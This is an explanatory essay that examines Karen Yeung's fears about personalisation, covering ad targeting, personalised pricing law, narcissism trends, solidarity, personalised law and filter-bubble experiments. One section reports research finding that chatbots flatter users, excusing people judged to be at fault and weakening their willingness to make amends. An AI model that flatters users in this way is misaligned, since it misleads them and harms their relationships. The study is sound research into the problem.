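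Software can also sort people by a characteristic that nobody programmed it to use. Kohl, Davey and Eisler (2019), in *Data-Driven Personalisation and the Law*, discuss a black Netflix subscriber who complained that the service had advertised a largely white comedy to her with a picture of two black actors in minor roles. Netflix denied targeting her by race. Kohl, Davey and Eisler think the denial was probably true, since software that recommends actors people have watched before could produce the same result.

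Datta and colleagues give Yeung stronger support in another of their experiments. They sent 500 browsers to websites about substance abuse, and Google then showed those browsers adverts for a rehabilitation centre 3,309 times, while a comparison group saw none. Yet Google's settings page, which was supposed to tell people about their advertising profiles, listed no interests for any of the 500, so someone who checked it would have found no explanation for the adverts. The researchers got the same result when they repeated the experiment.

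In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Meta had discriminated by showing Facebook adverts for typically female jobs mostly to women. The institute's rulings are not legally binding, but this one is better evidence for the third fear than the study Yeung chose, because it concerned job adverts and real Facebook users.

### Cherry picking and lemon dropping

Yeung draws on the legal scholar Akiva Miller for her fourth fear. He argues that when sellers rely on the same lasting facts about people, they will "cherry pick" the rich, giving them attention and the best offers, and "lemon drop" the poor.

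This differs from the worked example, in which people who could pay only £60 did at least as well with personal prices. Yeung uses the economists' terms "strong market" and "weak market" for the customers firms want and those they don't, but at ZipRecruiter the strong customers paid more. A company has good reason to offer poor people a discount if serving one more customer costs it almost nothing, and more reason to avoid them if they are expensive to serve or it expects them to buy little in future. Personalisation may therefore benefit a poor person who compares prices, while an equally poor sleeper pays more and a third gets no offer.

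Yeung illustrates the problem with British supermarkets. Waitrose aims at richer customers and Aldi at poorer ones, but an Aldi customer can walk into Waitrose and buy anything there at the same price as its regular customers, apart from any loyalty discounts. If she visits a personalised website aimed at rich people, she cannot know whether it is showing her the same prices and products it shows them.

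The comparison is a good one, though the customer could still ask a richer friend to look. It also makes physical shops look a little better than they are. The Aldi customer needs a Waitrose nearby, and retailers decide where to open shops partly based on who lives there. Physical shops can now personalise offers too. Groundwork Collaborative describes Instacart shopping trolleys with screens that can show offers based on a customer's history and location in the shop.

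None of these studies followed the same people from one seller to another, so they cannot show whether disadvantages accumulate as Miller expects. The insurance evidence comes closest, since many companies were looking for the same kind of customer, one who was reluctant to switch. But the regulator's evaluation does not show that these customers were poor.

### What the law requires

Since May 2022, EU consumer law has required traders to tell customers when they have used automated decision-making to personalise a price. They don't have to reveal whether other people are paying less. A customer who reads the notice learns that she has been profiled, but she can't use it to make the kind of price comparison that exposed Instacart.

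In August 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, proposed that companies should disclose personalised pricing in certain situations (MediaPost, *FTC Proposes 'Personalized Pricing' Disclosures*, 2026). The commission said it had no power to ban the practice but would act against companies that failed to disclose it, according to TechSpot's *The FTC is cracking down on companies that charge you a* (2026).

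The law firm Wiley's *Personalized Pricing Scrutiny Expands as FTC Previews Activity and Cities Join States* (2026) reports that New York State already requires disclosure of personalised pricing, and that Seattle's council has gone further by voting to ban it at grocery chains with at least 20 shops. The Seattle ban is due to start in September 2027. Law360's *NYC Becomes 2nd City To Ban Data-Driven Pricing* reports that New York's city council later approved a ban covering goods and services more widely.

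Seattle allows ordinary loyalty schemes and discounts for broad groups. Legislators have to be careful with such exceptions, because a shop that sets a price of £100 and sends selected customers a £40 voucher is in effect charging personalised prices. But a ban without exceptions could hurt people like the three in the worked example, who could afford the product only because the seller gave them a lower price.

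EU data protection law might also protect people who get worse offers. It restricts decisions that are made entirely by computer and have legal or "similarly significant" effects on someone. In 2018 Yeung wrote that nobody knew whether this covered adverts and promotional offers. Under guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities had revised earlier that year, typical targeted adverts, such as fashion adverts aimed at young women in Brussels, do not have such effects. An advert might have them if the profiling is very intrusive or the advertiser exploits someone's known vulnerabilities, and a personal price might if it is high enough to stop someone from buying.

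These guidelines draw the line in roughly the same place as Raz's test, but under them the rule doesn't cover most of the everyday offers that worry Yeung. Even when the rule does cover a decision, a company can often rely on the person's explicit consent. Kohl and colleagues expect that exception to weaken a protection that people already rarely used. They add that the EU's highest court has mostly confined data protection law to checking the information that goes into a decision. To challenge the decision itself as unfair, a person first has to find out that it was made, and then usually has to rely on other laws, such as those against discrimination.

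## Could personalisation weaken solidarity and democracy?

Yeung's fifth fear is that people will care less about one another if every service tries to please them individually. Her other fears are mostly about people who lose money, options or control, but this one applies even to the customers whom personalisation serves best. Although she describes the effects as "elusive", she counts this among her gravest concerns.

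### From personal tastes to narcissism

Her argument is a chain with four steps:

1. Services cater to each person's predicted tastes.
2. People come to think that their own tastes are centrally important.
3. Narcissism spreads until it becomes part of the culture.
4. Solidarity weakens, which means that people lose their sense of shared identity and mutual obligation, and with it their commitment to equality.

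Yeung gives evidence, mainly from histories of marketing and consultants' reports, that services cater to predicted tastes, but none that this changes how important people think their tastes are. She says only that it "may serve to reinforce and legitimate" the belief that their tastes are important. It may not, since people quickly stop noticing conveniences. For example, a driver doesn't feel important because her car remembers her seat position.

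Yeung distinguishes narcissism from consumerism, in which people judge themselves and others by what they own. In a narcissistic culture, people care most about satisfying their own tastes and opinions. She expects personalisation to encourage this attitude well beyond shopping, because it now also shapes the news and political messages people see. She supports this by citing *Bowling Alone*, Robert Putnam's book about the decline of American community life, which came out before most personalised services existed.

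Yeung's final step relies partly on a definition. She writes that a narcissist has no interest in or concern for others, so "a community of narcissists is a contradiction in terms". This is true if everyone is a complete narcissist, but people can become rather more self-absorbed and still look after their neighbours and pay their taxes.

Psychiatrists use the word "narcissism" for something much rarer. Freestone, Osman and Ibrahim (2020), in *On the uses and abuses of narcissism as a public health issue*, cite a review that put the average prevalence of narcissistic personality disorder at 0.26%, although some American research has produced much higher figures. They object to using a clinical term for broad social changes. Teenagers who post carefully edited pictures of themselves, for example, may lack self-belief and be looking for it. They also suggest that any rise in narcissistic traits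 could be a response to an increasingly unequal and individualised society. If so, the inequality in Yeung's fourth fear might help cause the self-absorption in her fifth.

### Has narcissism risen?

Researchers usually measure narcissism in the general population with the Narcissistic Personality Inventory, a questionnaire whose standard version has 40 items. Oberleiter, Stickel and Pietschnig (2024), in *A Farewell to the Narcissism Epidemic?*, combined results from 1,105 studies that used it between 1982 and 2023, covering 546,225 people in 55 countries. Scores fell over the period. Among American students who took the standard version, the average fell by 0.053 points a year, or about two points out of 40 in four decades.

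In an earlier analysis, *Egos deflating with the Great Recession* (2021), Twenge, Konrath and colleagues used 164 samples of American students, totalling 35,095 people, and large studies at two universities. They found that narcissism rose from 1982 to 2008 and then fell back to its original level. Oberleiter and colleagues, by contrast, found almost no change before 2008.

In both analyses, narcissism scores fell during the years that matter most for Yeung. Facebook introduced its News Feed in 2006 and made it far more personalised over the following decade. Personalisation also can't explain some earlier signs of growing self-regard. *Does a narcissism epidemic exist in modern western societies?* cites research in which 12% of adolescents agreed with the statement "I am an important person" in 1963, compared with 77–80% in 1992.

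These trends count against the idea that personalisation has made people much more narcissistic, but they can't rule out a smaller effect. The 2008 financial crisis or rising rates of depression and anxiety, for example, may have pushed scores down. Oberleiter and colleagues also mention a theory opposite to Yeung's, that social media reduces narcissism because people compare themselves with others' idealised lives.

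The few studies that reported separate scores for different parts of the questionnaire are more favourable to Yeung. Feelings of superiority declined, but willingness to exploit others rose slightly, and so did entitlement, which is close to what she has in mind. However, these results come from only about 21,000 people, unevenly spread over the years, and Oberleiter and colleagues consider them uncertain.

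### What flattery does to people

Experiments with chatbots can show what happens to someone when a service tells her what she wants to hear, which population averages cannot. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, studied sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with users or flatter them too much. They gave 11 AI models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had voted that every one of these posters was in the wrong, but on average the models said that the poster was not at fault in 51% of cases.

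The researchers then tested how such answers affect people. In one experiment, 804 participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read either a flattering reply or one that agreed with the Reddit readers. In another, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had set up either to flatter them or not.

| Change due to flattery, on a 7-point scale | Imagined dispute | Own dispute |
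|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising | −1.45 | −0.49 |

The flattering chatbot was less likely to mention the other person in the dispute or consider their point of view. Participants still rated its answers as better and were more willing to use it again. A company that trains its chatbot to please users may therefore make it more flattering without intending to. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) later published a version of the study in *Science* with three experiments and 2,405 participants, and again found that flattery made people less willing to take responsibility and repair conflicts.

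This is the best evidence that pleasing people can weaken their regard for others. It mainly tests the second step of Yeung's chain, and it suggests that relationships could be damaged before narcissism spreads. But the chatbot flattered everyone it was set up to flatter, without profiling them first. Recommending films that someone will probably like is also different from telling her that she was right to quarrel with her sister. And the researchers measured people's intentions immediately afterwards, so the results don't show whether anyone treated others worse, or for how long.

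### Why treat different people alike?

Yeung also makes an argument that doesn't depend on narcissism. Personalisation emphasises the differences between people, and she thinks a society that constantly emphasises them may lose the habit of treating people as equals. She draws on the legal scholar Frederick Schauer, whose book *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* defends general rules.

Schauer thinks equality matters most when we treat *unlike* cases alike, although people often define it as treating like cases alike. A rule that gives every citizen one vote, for example, ignores large differences in knowledge and interest in politics. Schauer suggests that "perhaps we are equals because we are a community", and he thinks ignoring such differences helps to create that community by drawing people's attention to what they share.

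Schauer says only that general rules have this effect "at times, though certainly not at all times", and accepts that they can be hard on people in unusual circumstances. His example is European integration, in which common rules reduced local variety but, he thought, benefited the larger group. By the time Yeung quoted him, Britain had voted to leave the European Union, so common rules evidently don't always make people feel they belong together.

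It is also unclear how far the argument applies to shops and streaming services. A factory sells everyone the same DVD to save money, and people don't see this as a sign of equal citizenship. A shared price or news broadcast might matter more, but Yeung doesn't distinguish uniformity that builds communities from uniformity that only saves money.

Yeung accepts that we should pay attention to some differences, and she sees nothing wrong with seeking out people who share our interests. She borrows a distinction from Joseph Turow, a scholar of media and marketing. "Segment-making" media, such as a magazine for beekeepers, help small groups to talk among themselves. "Society-making" media, such as a national evening news programme, can start conversations between groups. Turow thinks a healthy society needs both, because segment-making media tend to offer a narrow range of views and society-making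 media have often ignored minorities. Yeung therefore fears losing the balance between them, but she gives no way to tell when a society has lost it.

### Is personalisation really personal?

The legal scholar Uta Kohl (2021), in *The Pixelated Person*, calls personalisation "in some ways" a misnomer, because profiling always compares people with groups. A company puts each person in a very small category and treats her like everyone else in it.

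Kohl also defends some generalising, which she is willing to call stereotyping. An employer who hires on grades will sometimes reject a candidate who would have done the job better. But judging candidates without any such rule may produce more mistakes, and it makes decisions harder to understand. Students know that grades matter and can work to get good ones. Applying the same test to everyone also respects a form of equality, a point for which Kohl relies on the same book by Schauer that Yeung uses.

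Yeung uses Schauer against profiling and Kohl uses him to defend it, but they have different kinds of generalisation in mind. A grade requirement is a single rule that everyone can see, whereas a profile may combine thousands of facts in a way that nobody outside the company can inspect. It may then divide people into groups whose members don't know they belong together, and such groups are unlikely to produce much solidarity. Kohl limits her defence to generalisations that are accurate and don't disadvantage groups that have long suffered discrimination. She also accepts that companies use data to profile people who can't profile them in return, and that dividing people into tiny segments can fragment political communities.

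She therefore corrects Yeung's description more than she answers Yeung's fear. Someone may feel that a service revolves around them even if it shows the same things to 10,000 similar people.

Treating everyone alike can also mean ignoring what they need. A hospital that gave every patient the same dose of a drug would harm many of them, and few people would think it made the patients more of a community. A public health service can promise everyone care on the same terms and still treat each patient differently. Solidarity may depend on people having the same rights, even when they receive different treatment.

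### Should the law be personalised?

Yeung returned to the value of uniformity in *The death of law?*, an article with Timothy Endicott, a law professor at Oxford. Endicott and Yeung (2021) respond to scholars who want to replace some general laws with rules that a computer tailors to each person. A phone app, which they call a "legal satnav", could tell people what the law required of them at any moment.

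The case for such rules is that general ones fit many people badly. A single blood-alcohol limit lets some people drive when they are dangerous and stops others who would be safe. A computer that monitored each person's driving might do better. Endicott and Yeung do not object in principle to this, or to using computers to assess learner drivers.

Endicott and Yeung do object to a proposal by the legal scholars Ariel Porat and Lior Strahilevitz. When someone dies without a will, the law usually distributes her property by a fixed formula, starting with close relatives. Porat and Strahilevitz suggest using data about her to predict what she would have wanted. Endicott and Yeung reply with what they call the principle of private agency, that the state must treat people as capable of deciding certain important matters for themselves. In their view, a will counts because someone made it, not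 because it is good evidence of her preferences. Similarly, an uncle would have no reason to thank his niece for a present that a computer sent him because it correctly predicted she would like to send one.

This reply works better against replacing wills than against the actual proposal, which concerns people who haven't made a will. They could still make one, and the existing formula isn't their decision either. Endicott and Yeung's better answer is that inheritance law has aims besides satisfying the dead, such as providing for children.

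Their second principle, public agency, requires officials to be able to act for reasons and answer for what they do. Suppose an overworked tribunal could pass its simpler cases either to newly qualified lawyers or to a computer that perfectly predicted its decisions. Endicott and Yeung would choose the lawyers, even if the lawyers sometimes disagreed with the tribunal, because they would listen to arguments and judge them. The computer would only simulate a judgment, and nobody would be responsible for it. Endicott and Yeung admit that human judges can be arbitrary and accept this for the sake of public agency, but they don't estimate how much harm it does.

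Both principles rule out replacing elections with predictions of how people would vote, because even if perfect predictions produced the same government as an election, voters would not have chosen it.

Uniformity is sometimes valuable for practical reasons. Everyone has to drive on the same side of the road, whichever side they prefer. But traffic lights don't have to give every direction equal time, and software can adjust them to the traffic without treating anyone unjustly.

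The voting age is the example closest to Yeung's fifth fear. People mature at different rates, so a computer might identify capable voters more accurately than an age limit does. Endicott and Yeung would still keep a single age, because it shows that the community refuses to rank its adult members by the quality of their judgement. This is Schauer's argument, and it is convincing in this case. The example also supports Kohl, since a voting age is a generalisation about young people that is wrong about many of them.

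The example suggests a narrower fear, that personalisation threatens equality most when it affects rights people hold as members of a community. A film service doesn't decide who belongs to the community, so its recommendations are much less of a threat.

### Filter bubbles and divided voters

News feeds are harder to classify because they are commercial services that also affect how people take part in politics. In her hypernudge paper, Yeung warned that people were retreating into "filter bubbles", the writer Eli Pariser's term for the limited selection of information that software shows each person. She thought this would deprive them of the "shared, diverse and unexpected experiences" that democracy needs.

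Sharing an experience is different from seeing diverse views. People who all watch the same news programme share an experience, even if the programme presents only one point of view. A feed can show people opinions from all sides without any two of them seeing the same posts.

In *Five fears*, Yeung connects personalised media with political polarisation. She concedes that it is "impossible to prove" that such media caused the divisions visible in recent elections, but thinks it "far from implausible" that they contributed significantly. She points to the alleged microtargeting in American and British campaigns, but gives no evidence that this microtargeting divided voters.

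During the 2020 American election, Guess and colleagues tested whether changing people's feeds changed their attitudes (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, 2023). For three months, they gave some Facebook and Instagram users feeds that showed the newest posts first instead of the usual personalised ranking. These users spent much less time on the platforms, but the change had no significant effect on how polarised they were in their views on issues or their feelings about the other party.

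Nyhan and colleagues (2023) tested the filter bubble more directly in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, an experiment with 23,377 Facebook users. They cut the content some users saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third. This had no measurable effect on any of eight sets of attitudes, including hostility to the other party.

A later experiment did find an effect. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi and colleagues, 2025) describes how a browser extension rearranged the feeds of 1,256 users of X for ten days during the 2024 American election campaign. Some users saw fewer posts expressing hostility to the other party or contempt for democracy, and others saw more. Those who saw fewer felt warmer towards the other party and those who saw more felt colder, by about two points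 on a 100-point scale.

The three experiments test whether feeds divide people politically, not whether they make anyone narcissistic. Together they suggest hostile posts do more harm than personalisation itself. A personalised feed may spread hostility if hostile posts keep people's attention, but so could a feed that showed everyone the same angry posts.

These experiments are weaker evidence about the long run. Participants had already used social media for years, and most people around them kept their usual feeds. Even feeds that showed the newest posts first differed from person to person, because users followed different accounts. None of the experiments gave a whole community the same things to read and watch, so they do not settle whether personalisation erodes shared experience, as Yeung fears.
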